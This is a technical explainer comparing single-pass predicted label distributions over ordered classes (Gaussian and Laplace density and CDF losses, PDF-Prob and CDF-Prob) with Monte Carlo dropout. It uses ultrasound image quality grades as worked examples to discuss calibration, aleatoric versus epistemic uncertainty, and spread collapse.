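# Uncertainty from one forward pass: predicted label distributions over ordered classes compared with Monte Carlo dropout

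## Ordered labels, repeated gradings and two kinds of uncertainty

Neural networks can learn to grade images on ordered scales, such as Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent, from grades given by human experts. But a cardiologist may grade the quality of the same heart ultrasound as Fair one month and Good another. *On Modelling Label Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Girgis and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which one senior cardiologist regraded several thousand recordings after two months and changed nearly half of the grades. Some inconsistency is ordinary in medicine. The review *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (2024) found studies that put the variability within and between observers at 5% to 40%, depending on the specialty and the dataset.

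If a network trained on such grades reports a single grade for that recording, it leaves out that the expert might as easily have given another. The network can instead predict a distribution over the grades in one run. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. Both methods produce a number called uncertainty, but the two numbers have different sources, and a user who confuses them may collect the wrong data or trust the wrong prediction.

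### Ordinal classes and label distributions

Grades like these are ordinal classes, labels with a natural order but no guaranteed equal spacing. *Classifier Pooling for Modern Ordinal Classification* (2026) gives the example of cancer, where the step from stage 1 to stage 2 need not equal the step from stage 2 to stage 3. The average of two grades therefore depends on the numbers assigned to them. If Poor to Excellent become 1, 2, 3 and 4, then a Poor and an Excellent average 2.5, and so do a Fair and a Good. If they become 1, 2, 3 and 10, the order is the same, but the first pair averages 5.5 and the second still averages 2.5. The problem is milder for the ultrasound grades because Liao and colleagues tied them to a percentage scale, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%, though a cardiologist's judgement may not move evenly along that scale.

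A forward pass runs an input through a network once to get an output. In an ordinary network with fixed weights, repeated passes on the same input give the same output, such as a probability of 0.45 for the label Fair. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) distinguishes point outputs, such as a class name, from distribution outputs, which describe a full probability distribution, usually through its parameters.

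For graded images, the natural target is the label distribution, the probability of each class for one input. If ten gradings of a recording gave five Fair, four Good and one Excellent, the estimated distribution over the four classes would be 0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Most datasets hold only one grading per image, however, so a network has to learn the spread from how grades vary across similar images.

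Some networks describe the spread as a curve over a continuous quality scale, here from 0 to 1. The probability density function (PDF) gives the curve's height at each point, and the area under it over an interval is the probability of a value in that interval. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives the probability of a value at or below a point. For a bell-shaped Gaussian curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the density at the centre is about 4, which cannot be a probability because it exceeds 1. The CDF is about 0.006 at 0.25 and 0.5 at the centre, so the Fair band between those points has a probability of about 0.494. Good has the same probability by symmetry, and Poor and Excellent share the remaining 1.2%. A mean on a class boundary therefore gives an almost even split between the two neighbouring grades.

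### Likelihood, cross-entropy and calibration

Likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed label (on a continuous scale, the density there). Suppose a network outputs 0.05, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10 for the four grades of the cardiologist's recording. The likelihood of the first grading, Fair, is 0.45, that of the later Good is 0.40, and that of both together is 0.18 if the two gradings are independent. Training normally minimizes the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which for class labels is the cross-entropy loss. In this example the loss is 0.80 for Fair and 0.92 for Good, an average of 0.86. A network that puts 0.97 on Fair and 0.01 on each other grade has losses of 0.03 and 4.61, an average of 2.32. An even split between Fair and Good gives an average of 0.69, the lowest possible for this pair.

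More generally, the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true one, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) state in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Losses with this property are called proper scoring rules, and a network trained with one can learn a sensible spread from single grades. If half of the recordings that look alike are graded Fair and half Good, putting all the probability on one grade gives a high loss. This guarantee applies to the expected loss, but a network trains on a finite sample. Guo and colleagues found that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence, which makes its probabilities on new data less reliable.

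Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual measure of the gap is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences with weights for the size of the bins:

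ECE = Σ (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose 300 predictions have an average confidence of 0.90 and 240 of them are right, while another 100 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 62 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.02, and the ECE is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.08.

The figure can understate miscalibration. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. If half the predictions in a bin state 0.62 and are right 72% of the time, and the other half state 0.68 and are right 58% of the time, the bin shows no gap, although every prediction is off by ten points. Finer bins do not fully solve this, because each then holds fewer examples. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator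 of the squared version of the error is reliable on finite data without some assumptions.

The common form of ECE is also incomplete for ordinal classes, because it checks only the probability of the top class. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this is a weaker condition than calibration of the whole distribution. A network may correctly assign 0.6 to Good but assign the other 0.4 to Poor when it belongs on Fair. Good calibration implies little about a single recording. A network that returned the overall frequencies of the four grades for every recording would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling a contested recording from a clear one.

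Networks' ECE scores have also changed over time. Guo and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that some later model families were both accurate and well calibrated.

### What would reduce the uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty, or data noise, is the scatter in the label that remains for a given input however much training data there is. *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty that someone with perfect knowledge of the true distribution would still face. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. A record of past tosses can't settle whether the coin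 will land heads or tails. A person who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary.

One ultrasound recording shows a common view of the heart and comes from a machine that supplied much of the training set. The image is on the border between Fair and Good, and cardiologists split evenly over it. An estimate of the share of Good grades has a standard error of 25 percentage points with four similar recordings and 2.5 points with 400. More data make the estimate more precise, but the cardiologists remain evenly divided. Valdenegro-Toro accordingly lists disagreement between annotators under data uncertainty.

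Suppose a recording comes from a type of machine that is absent from the training set. The picture is sharp and every cardiologist would grade it Excellent, so there is almost no aleatoric uncertainty. But the training data don't constrain the network's output for this image, so the output depends on how the fitted function extrapolates. Labelled recordings from the new machine would provide that constraint.

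The extra recordings would have to come from the new machine. The textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data could reduce, therefore holds only if the data are of the right sort. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with two regions. All the training examples lie in the first, where the labels are coin flips, while a single hidden bit determines every label in the second. Examples from the first region carry no information about the bit, so uncertainty about the second region stays at its maximum however many of them are added. One labelled example from the second region removes that uncertainty completely. In the same way, ten thousand more recordings from the old machines might not reduce uncertainty about the new one at all.

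The class probabilities of an ordinary network do not reliably separate the two recordings. Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns raw scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) explains that such a layer can learn intermediate probabilities where classes overlap, but does not by itself lower the network's confidence far from the training data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tested this by showing pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. The test used entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Entropy is zero for a certain prediction and 0.69 (in natural logarithms) for an even split between two classes. The entropies for the clothing overlapped heavily with those for the ambiguous digits, so a user who saw only the entropy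 could not reliably tell an ambiguous digit from a shoe.

### Noise depends on the inputs and the model

The split over the first recording is irreducible only if the model has nothing else to go on. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when a model has one feature and separate when it has two. A second view of the heart could likewise help separate Fair from Good for the contested ultrasound. Suppose it divides the recordings on the Fair–Good border into two groups, one in which 90% of the grades are Fair and one in which 90% are Good. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, and much of what had looked like noise is now predictable. However, each group has fewer examples, and the model has more to fit. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that adding features tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty.

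*Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof of the first half of this. The entropy of the label given two measurements never exceeds its entropy given one of them, and the difference is the information the second measurement adds. The paper's hospital data show both effects. With only basic patient records, the models detected none of the *E. coli* infections. Adding blood tests raised the share detected to 2%, and adding microbiological cultures raised it to 40%. For hyperlipidemia (high blood fats), the share detected fell from 77% to 66% when blood tests were added. The theorem applies to the true distribution, but a model that estimates it from limited data can get worse with more inputs.

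The missing input may lie outside the image. Liao and colleagues suspected that the cardiologist graded each recording partly by comparing it with the ones just before it. If so, a network that also received the previous recording could predict some of the inconsistency that appears random to a network given one recording at a time.

The predicted spread also depends on the choice of model. If a network cannot represent a detail that separates Fair from Good, its best fit spreads probability over both, and the output looks like real disagreement among graders. This is one reason to check predicted spreads against repeated grades. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the literature has caused confusion by using "aleatoric" both for the randomness of the process that generates the data and for a quantity computed from a model's own predictions. The computed quantity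 is at best an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and it can be a poor one.

### Distributions over labels and over label distributions

A probability of 0.5 on each of two classes can describe very different situations. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that uses an X-ray to predict whether a bone needs a cast, and assigns a probability of 50%. The scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would divide evenly, or it may have a clear answer that the model cannot determine.

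Distinguishing these cases requires a second level of probability. A first-order distribution gives a probability to each label, and a second-order distribution gives a probability to each possible label distribution. For the ambiguous scan, the second-order distribution puts all its weight on "50% cast, 50% no cast". For the clear scan, it puts half its weight on "100% cast" and half on "0% cast". Both average out to 50%, but the variance of the cast probability is zero in the first case and 0.25, the largest possible value, in the second. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, conclude that the uncertainty of a single probabilistic predictor is "purely aleatoric", because the predictor uses one model and outputs one distribution. This describes what the output can represent, but the 50% may still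 result from ignorance that the output doesn't show.

Ordinary calibration cannot distinguish the two situations, because half of the scans with a prediction of 50% need a cast in either one. Ahdritz and colleagues show that one label per scan cannot distinguish them either if the model cannot tell the scans apart and no scan appears twice, but two independent labels per scan can. The two doctors disagree on half of the scans if the scans are ambiguous and on none if they are clear. A second grading of old images therefore provides information that no number of new images with one grade each could provide. The cardiologist's repeated grades count as two independent labels per image if two months were enough to forget the first grade.

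A curve over the quality scale and a list of four class probabilities are both first-order distributions, and one forward pass can produce either. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles of separately trained networks approximate a second-order distribution by collecting predictions from different versions of a model. Standard formulas then divide the total uncertainty into two parts. Evidential networks try to output a second-order distribution directly, in one pass. What a single pass can estimate about an ordered grade, and what requires several models, is therefore largely an empirical question.

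## Predicting a mean and a spread with a density function

A network that predicts a quality score needs only one more output to predict how widely the grades scatter around that score. *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (Nix and Weigend, 1994) described such a network and a loss for training it. Liao and colleagues applied the method to the ultrasound grades and called it PDF-Prob.

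In PDF-Prob, a convolutional network extracts features from each of ten consecutive frames of a recording, and a recurrent layer combines them over time. Two small output modules share the combined features. One computes f(x), the mean of the grades for input x on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other computes g(x), their standard deviation. Each module ends in a logistic function, which keeps its output between 0 and 1. Nix and Weigend instead predicted the variance and used an exponential to keep it positive. They also gave the variance output its own hidden layer, because features learned for the mean were often too limited to predict the spread.

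### The Gaussian loss

The method treats each label y as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean f(x) and standard deviation g(x). The density at the label is

p(y | x) = 1 ÷ (g(x) √(2π)) × exp(−(y − f(x))² ÷ (2 g(x)²))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this density. Without the constant ½ ln 2π, which affects neither output, the loss for one example is

loss = ½ × [(y − f(x))² ÷ g(x)² + ln g(x)²]

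Liao and colleagues print the average of this expression with a minus sign in front. The minus sign is a mistake, since minimizing that version would favour the worst possible fit.

The first term measures the error relative to the predicted spread, so a larger g makes it smaller. The second term grows with g, which keeps the network from predicting a large spread for every input. If v is the expected squared error at a given input and s is g², the expected loss is ½ (v/s + ln s), and its slope with respect to s is (s − v) ÷ 2s². The slope is negative when s is below v and positive when s is above it, so the loss is lowest when g² equals the expected squared error. At that point the loss is ½ (1 + ln v), which falls as v falls. The best f is therefore the mean of the labels, which minimizes the expected squared error, and the best g² is their variance.

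Suppose half the labels for a group of similar recordings are 0.375 and half are 0.625, the midpoints of the Fair and Good bands. The mean is 0.5 and every label lies 0.125 away from it, so the best g is 0.125, which gives an average loss of −1.58. With the same mean, halving g to 0.0625 raises the loss to −0.77, and doubling it to 0.25 raises it to −1.26, so the loss penalises overconfidence more than excessive caution here.

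### Learning a spread from single grades

The dataset contains no label for g. Maximizing the likelihood trains g² toward what Nix and Weigend call an "invented" target, the squared error of the predicted mean. Each example pushes g² up if its squared error is larger than the current g², and down if it is smaller.

One grade per recording is enough because similar recordings share the network's weights. If seven of ten similar recordings are graded Fair and three Good, the mean is 0.45. Each Fair label has a squared error of 0.0056 and each Good label 0.0306. Unless the network can distinguish the three Good recordings from the others, it can't raise g for them alone, so training moves g for all ten toward the square root of the average squared error, 0.0131, which is about 0.115. The same indirect training works for classifiers. In *UDF-GMA*, Luo, Gooya and Ho (2025) used only ordinary class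 labels to train a network on videos of infants' movements, and the network had a separate output for data noise.

Nix and Weigend tested their method on artificial data with a known noise level that varied with the input. After they trained it on 1,000 examples, 67.0% of the errors on new data were smaller than one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% were smaller than two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. The predicted spread had a correlation of 0.55 with the size of the individual errors. Even the true spread had a correlation of only 0.58, because the noise level does not determine the size of each error.

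But g² matches the squared error of the network's own mean, and that error has two sources:

expected squared error = variance of the labels + (f(x) − true mean)²

If the network predicts 0.375 for the evenly split recordings, the expected squared error is 0.0156 + 0.0156 = 0.0313, and the best g rises from 0.125 to 0.177. Nix and Weigend used this sensitivity to errors in the mean in a second experiment, on measurements of a laser's intensity. They expected no noise except a small, constant rounding error, so they used the predicted spread to map where the network fitted badly. For the ultrasound grades, calling g aleatoric uncertainty assumes that the error of the mean is small.

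### Memorized labels and a vanishing spread

If f(x) equals a training label exactly, the first term of the loss is zero and only ln g remains. The loss is then −2.3 at g = 0.1, −4.6 at 0.01 and −6.9 at 0.001, and it has no lower bound as g approaches zero. A network with enough capacity to memorize its training grades can therefore keep lowering the loss by shrinking g, without reducing its errors on new recordings.

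Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* that the loss has no finite minimum in an idealized version of the problem, where the mean and the spread can be any sufficiently smooth functions. The usual defence against memorization is regularization, a penalty that favours simpler functions. Penalizing only one of the two outputs still leaves the loss with no finite minimum, so both need a penalty. Penalizing the mean too strongly causes the opposite failure: f becomes almost flat, and the network treats the differences between inputs as noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues found a comparatively narrow range of settings between these two failures where both outputs adapted sensibly to the data.

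Stopping training early also limits the collapse, but the best stopping point may differ for the mean and the spread. In *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation*, Regier (2026) followed one training run on simulated data. The estimate of the mean improved for 337 passes through the training set, while the calibration of the spread steadily worsened. The likelihood on held-out data was best at pass 278, a compromise between the two.

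A more direct remedy is to fit the spread to errors on examples that were not used to train the mean. Nix and Weigend already did this by training the mean on one half of the data and the spread on its squared errors in the other half, then training both together. Regier's version, called cross-fitting, uses all the data for both purposes. It divides the training set into, say, ten parts and trains ten networks to predict the mean, each on all but one of the parts. Each network's errors are measured on the part left out of its training, and another network is trained to predict the spread from all these errors.

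In a test with 200 unknown quantities and 10,000 simulated examples, Regier compared the squared errors on new data with the predicted variances. The ratio should average 1. It was 1.095 for ordinary training with early stopping and 0.993 with cross-fitting. When the errors came from networks that had trained on the same examples, the ratio rose to 1.150 even though the mean was just as accurate, so reusing the labels caused the increase. But with only 2 or 10 unknown quantities, cross-fitting made almost no difference to the likelihood, so it may not help much with a single quality score.

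Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, found a much stronger collapse in large networks that they trained until the mean stopped improving. The predicted spreads shrank almost to zero, but they often remained in the right order, with larger values for less predictable inputs. Multiplying them all by one constant, fitted on held-out data, restored a usable scale. Jordahn and colleagues also propose training only the mean first, then freezing the network and fitting simple linear outputs for the spread on held-out examples. On photographs of faces labelled with age, this gave an average negative log-likelihood of 3.25, against 3.37 for a rescaled network trained with the ordinary Gaussian loss. The errors in predicted age were almost the same. On one molecular dataset, 200 held-out examples were enough for the method to outperform the jointly trained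 networks.

### Poor fit that passes for noise

The Gaussian loss also changes how strongly each example corrects the mean. The slope of the loss with respect to f is (f − y) ÷ g², so a large predicted spread weakens the correction. If one recording has an error of 0.25 and a g of 0.25, and another has 0.05 for both, their corrections have sizes 4 and 20. The recording with the larger error has a fifth of the other's influence, whereas under an ordinary squared-error loss it would have five times the other's influence.

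This weighting is useful when the spread is real, because labels from noisy regions carry less information about the mean. Nix and Weigend found that giving these labels less weight improved the predicted mean on new data in both of their experiments. They also warned that a large error early in training may only mean that the network has not learned that region yet. The network then raises g there, which weakens the corrections and leaves the region badly fitted. Their procedure avoids this by training the mean alone first.

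In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network on a sine curve of height 0.4 with noise of 0.01. With squared error, the network reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian loss, it still missed part of the curve after 10 million updates and predicted a wide spread there. The loss's weighting of examples had the same effect as sampling the badly fitted region about a hundred times less often than uniform sampling would.

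Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by g^(2β). Training treats this factor as a constant, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. The correction to the mean becomes (f − y) ÷ g^(2−2β). Setting β to 0 gives the original loss, and 1 gives the same correction as squared error. Seitzer and colleagues recommend 0.5, which divides the error by g instead of g². The two recordings above, with errors of 0.25 and 0.05, then have equal influence.

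On a simulated robot task, β = 0.5 reduced the typical error of the mean from 0.00163 to 0.00096. On twelve standard regression datasets, it improved on the original loss but did not match plain squared error. It was among the most accurate methods on seven datasets, compared with five for the original loss and all twelve for squared error. A more accurate mean did not always bring a better distribution. When the networks generated images of clothing, β = 0.5 reduced the error but also lowered the likelihood. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that the right weighting depends on whether the examples with a high predicted spread are noisy or merely difficult, which cannot be determined from the loss alone.

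Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, objected that Seitzer and colleagues had not checked the calibration of the predicted variances. Their own method trains the mean with squared error and prevents the training of the spread from changing the shared features. The mean is then provably as accurate as that of a network without a spread output, but the shared features contain only what helps to predict the mean. If images from two ultrasound machines receive the same average grade but graders disagree more about images from one of them, nothing in the training makes the shared features distinguish the machines. In the age-prediction test by Jordahn and colleagues, the method's negative log-likelihood was 3.60, worse than the 3.43 of a network that used the same spread for every photograph.

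Rare labels are especially likely to be down-weighted, because the network has seen few examples of them and makes large errors on them. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the weighting, so that a high predicted spread or a rare label increases an example's influence on the mean. On two collections of face photographs and one set of virus proteins, the method gave the best results for rare labels on two of three measures. It also changes how the network organizes its features, so the weighting may not be the only reason for these results. This weighting could help with an uncommon ultrasound grade, but it would also give extra influence to contested recordings, where a better estimate of the mean cannot remove the disagreement.

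Later experiments suggest that down-weighting is less common in practice than the sine curve implies. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see it when they trained until the mean converged. They suspect that earlier studies often stopped training when the held-out likelihood was best, before the mean had finished improving, as happened in Regier's run. Predicting a spread can even make the mean more accurate. In *Halo*, Cataldo (2026) added a spread output to three models that forecast electricity prices, and this reduced the mean's error in 28 of 30 comparisons. Two of the models used β-NLL, but the third used an unmodified Laplace likelihood instead of a Gaussian one and improved in all ten of its comparisons. Whether the spread output harms the mean therefore has to be tested for each task. The fair comparison, which Stirn and colleagues proposed, is with the same network trained without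 that output.

### Midpoints in place of grades

The Gaussian loss requires a number for y, but the cardiologist supplied a class. PDF-Prob replaces each class with the midpoint of its band, so Poor, Fair, Good and Excellent become 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Recordings near the top and bottom of the Fair band therefore have the same label.

Using midpoints as labels can also make the spread vanish. If every recording in a similar group is graded Fair, all the labels are exactly 0.375 and the best g is zero, even with unlimited data and no memorization. Nix and Weigend had a related problem with the laser, whose intensity was recorded in steps of 1. A reading could be off by as much as 0.5, so they did not let the variance fall below 0.5², or 0.25. The same rule for bands of width 0.25 would keep g at 0.125 or more, but 0.125 is also the correct value for recordings split evenly between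 Fair and Good, so g would not distinguish an undisputed recording from a contested one. A floor of 0.07, roughly the standard deviation of values spread evenly over one band, would still distinguish them.

For classes without a percentage scale, g depends on the numbers assigned to them, just as an average grade does. An even split between Good and Excellent has a standard deviation of 0.5 if the two grades count as 3 and 4, but 3.5 if they count as 3 and 10.

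The loss uses the density at the class midpoint, not the probability of the class. In an example from Liao and colleagues, the density at the midpoint of Good is about 4.2, while the same Gaussian assigns a probability of 0.83 to the whole Good band. The negative logarithms are −1.44 and 0.19, so the two quantities give different training signals. To get class probabilities from PDF-Prob, Liao and colleagues divide the density at each midpoint by the sum of the densities at all four midpoints. In the example, this gives Good a probability of 0.97, well above the Gaussian's 0.83. Their variant CDF-Prob trains on the probability of the band itself. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the loss cannot fall below zero however small g becomes.

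## Class probabilities from a cumulative distribution function

CDF-Prob has the same two outputs as PDF-Prob, f(x) and g(x), but treats each grade as an interval. The label Good means only that the quality lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and training raises the probability of that interval under the predicted curve.

### From two outputs to four probabilities

Let F be the CDF of a curve with mean f(x) and standard deviation g(x). For a Gaussian,

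F(b) = Φ((b − f(x)) ÷ g(x))

where Φ is the CDF of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. CDF-Prob evaluates F at the five class boundaries, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and takes the difference between neighbouring values to get the area over each band. A Gaussian extends beyond both ends of the scale, so the four areas sum to less than 1. Dividing each area by their sum gives the class probabilities:

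P(class) = [F(upper boundary) − F(lower boundary)] ÷ [F(1) − F(0)]

Training minimizes the cross-entropy, and for a new recording Liao and colleagues report g(x) as the uncertainty.

Suppose the network predicts f = 0.6 and g = 0.1. The boundary between Fair and Good is one standard deviation below the mean, where the CDF is 0.159, and the boundary between Good and Excellent is 1.5 standard deviations above it, where the CDF is 0.933. The probability of Good is the difference, about 0.77. The loss is 0.26 if the cardiologist chose Good, 1.84 if they chose Fair and 8.4 if they chose Poor. With g = 0.2, the loss for Good rises to 0.74 and the loss for Fair falls to 1.29.

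The table compares these areas with the class probabilities that PDF-Prob would derive from the midpoint densities of the same curves.

| Grade | Area, g = 0.1 | Midpoint density, g = 0.1 | Area, g = 0.2 | Midpoint density, g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Fair | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Good | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Excellent | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

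For the narrower curve, the midpoint densities overstate the confidence in Good by 13 percentage points. The curve is at 8% of its peak height at Fair's midpoint, 0.375, but rises to 61% at the 0.5 boundary with Good, so the midpoint density misses most of the probability that Fair gets from the part of its band next to Good. The wider curve changes less within a band, so the two methods give nearly the same probabilities. They also agree when a narrow curve is centred on a boundary, because both then split the probability evenly between the two neighbouring classes.

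Liao and colleagues' density example uses base-10 logarithms, which matters when checking these figures against it. A density of 4.2 has a base-10 logarithm of 0.62 and a natural logarithm of 1.44. Changing the base only multiplies the loss by a constant, so it does not affect which f and g are best.

### Laplace curves and mixtures

Liao and colleagues also used the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian and heavier tails. An (2021), in *Sample variance of rounded variables*, writes its density in terms of the standard deviation. In the notation used here, it is

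p(y | x) = 1 ÷ (√2 g(x)) × exp(−√2 |y − f(x)| ÷ g(x))

Integrating the density gives the CDF:

F(b) = ½ exp(−√2 (f(x) − b) ÷ g(x)) for b below f(x)

F(b) = 1 − ½ exp(−√2 (b − f(x)) ÷ g(x)) for b at or above f(x)

Many software libraries describe a Laplace distribution by a scale parameter, which equals the standard deviation divided by √2. Comparing its spread with that of a Gaussian requires converting this scale to a standard deviation first.

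With f = 0.6 and g = 0.1 as the standard deviation, the Laplace curve gives Poor 0.003, Fair 0.12, Good 0.82 and Excellent 0.06. Good and Poor are both more probable than under the Gaussian, Poor by a factor of about fifteen. If the cardiologist graded this recording Poor, the loss would be 5.7 instead of 8.4. An occasional outlying grade therefore has less influence on a network with Laplace curves.

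A third version mixes ten curves. Each has its own mean, standard deviation and weight, and the weights sum to 1. The area over a band is the weighted sum of the areas under the ten curves:

area = Σ weight × [F(upper boundary) − F(lower boundary)]

The rest of the method stays the same. Unlike a single Gaussian or Laplace curve, a mixture can be lopsided or have two peaks.

A mixture has no single g to report. If two curves have equal weights, means of 0.375 and 0.625 and standard deviations of 0.05, the standard deviation of the mixture is 0.13, because most of the scatter comes from the distance between the means. The general formula is

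variance = Σ weight × (g² + f²) − (Σ weight × f)²

with f and g here referring to each component. Ten components also have 29 free parameters (ten means, ten standard deviations and nine weights), while the probabilities of four grades have only three. Very different mixtures can therefore fit the same grades equally well, so the positions of the individual peaks may mean little.

### A loss that stops at zero

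Once the network has memorized the training grades, the density loss falls without limit as g shrinks, but the CDF-Prob loss levels off near zero. For a recording labelled Good with f at the middle of the band, the CDF-Prob loss is 0.24 at g = 0.1, 0.012 at g = 0.05 and less than a millionth at g = 0.025. Below that, its gradient with respect to g is close to zero.

But the lowest possible loss is still zero, and a network that has memorized its training grades can approach it by making every curve narrow. Such a network would be as overconfident on new recordings as an ordinary classifier that has memorized its labels, so CDF-Prob still needs regularization, early stopping or a check on held-out grades.

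With the new loss, a large g still tends to weaken the correction to the mean. For a recording graded Poor with f = 0.6, the slope of the loss with respect to f is about 38 at g = 0.1 and 10 at g = 0.2. With the density loss and the midpoint of Poor as the label, the slopes are 48 and 12.

Very narrow curves also cause a numerical problem. With f = 0.15 and g = 0.1, for example, the lower boundary of Excellent is six standard deviations above the mean. If the grade is Excellent, its true probability under the curve is about one in a billion, which gives a loss of 20.7. But in 32-bit arithmetic the CDF rounds to exactly 1 at both boundaries of the band, so the subtraction gives zero and the loss becomes infinite. Adding a small floor to the probability or calculating the difference on a logarithmic scale can avoid this.

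### Spreads that the grades cannot reveal

A network trained on grades can learn g only from how g affects the proportions of grades. If f is 0.625, the Good band extends 0.125 on either side. Standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.002 both make almost every grade Good, so no feasible number of grades would distinguish them. The exact position of f is just as uncertain, since a narrow curve at 0.6 produces the same grades as one at 0.65.

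An's results show how a similar loss of information affects PDF-Prob, whose midpoints are in effect rounded values. If σ is the true standard deviation and w the width of the rounding interval, the usual approximation for the variance after rounding is

variance of rounded values = σ² + w² ÷ 12

For bands of width 0.25, the second term is 0.0052. An shows that the approximation holds only when the curve is wide enough relative to the bands, and gives an exact formula for Laplace curves on a scale without ends. If a curve is centred on a band and its true standard deviation is 0.25, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.259 after values are rounded to band midpoints. A true standard deviation of 0.025 becomes 0.007, because nearly every value rounds to the same midpoint.

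CDF-Prob corrects for rounding where the curve is wide, because it models the intervals explicitly. But it cannot recover a narrow spread that did not affect the grades.

Replacing an interval with a single value can also bias the mean. *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) analyses samples from a Gaussian with a known spread and an unknown mean, where the observer learns only which region contains each sample. Averaging the centres of the regions can leave an error comparable to the radius of a region, however many samples there are. If f is 0.53 and g is 0.01, nearly every grade is Good and the midpoints average about 0.625.

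Kalavasis and colleagues call a division into regions identifiable if different means always produce different proportions across the regions. On a line, when the spread is known, any division into two or more intervals meets this condition. But the number of samples needed rises steeply when the regions carry little information about the mean, so estimating an identifiable quantity can still be impractical.

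An unknown spread requires at least two boundaries inside the scale. Let z₁ and z₂ be the distances of two boundaries b₁ and b₂ from the mean in standard deviations, which the proportion of grades below each boundary determines. Then

g = (b₂ − b₁) ÷ (z₂ − z₁)

In the first example above, 15.9% of the grades fall below 0.5 and 93.3% below 0.75. The corresponding distances from f are −1 and 1.5 in units of g, so g is 0.25 ÷ 2.5 = 0.1, and f is 0.1 above the lower boundary, at 0.6. With only two possible grades there is one boundary, and the grades determine only its distance from f divided by g. A curve twice as far from the boundary and twice as wide fits equally well.

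Recordings evenly split between two neighbouring grades have almost the same problem. If f is 0.5, g = 0.01 and g = 0.08 both give half Fair and half Good. They differ only in the share of grades outside these two bands, which is about one in 560 even when g = 0.08. The network's estimate of g for such recordings depends largely on how it generalizes from recordings whose grades cover three or more bands.

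For this reason, g alone is an unreliable measure of disagreement. A recording with f = 0.625 and g = 0.05 would receive the grade Good 99% of the time, while one with f = 0.5 and g = 0.01 would divide the graders evenly. Ranking by g would wrongly imply more disagreement about the first recording. The class probabilities rank the two correctly because they also depend on how close f is to a boundary.

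### The ends of the scale

When much of a curve lies beyond 0 or 1, renormalization changes its shape. With f = 0.95 and g = 0.2, about 40% of the Gaussian lies above 1. CDF-Prob removes this part and scales up the rest. The remaining curve has a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so reporting g would overstate the spread by about half.

After renormalization, the standard deviation can be much smaller than g. For example, a Gaussian with f = 0.5 and g = 1 is almost flat between 0 and 1, and its renormalized standard deviation is only 0.28. Doubling g would hardly change the class probabilities. Near the ends of the interval, and for very wide curves, f and g still determine the label distribution but no longer equal its mean and standard deviation.

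Renormalization also pulls f towards the ends of the scale. If a recording always receives the grade Good, the loss at a given g is lowest with f near the middle of the band, but if it always receives Excellent, the loss keeps falling as f moves past the middle. With g = 0.1, the probability of Excellent is 0.88 at f = 0.875 and 0.99 at f = 1, because a larger f moves more of the curve beyond the scale, where renormalization discards it. If f also serves as the quality score, recordings that always receive the lowest or highest grade will get more extreme scores than the midpoints of their bands.

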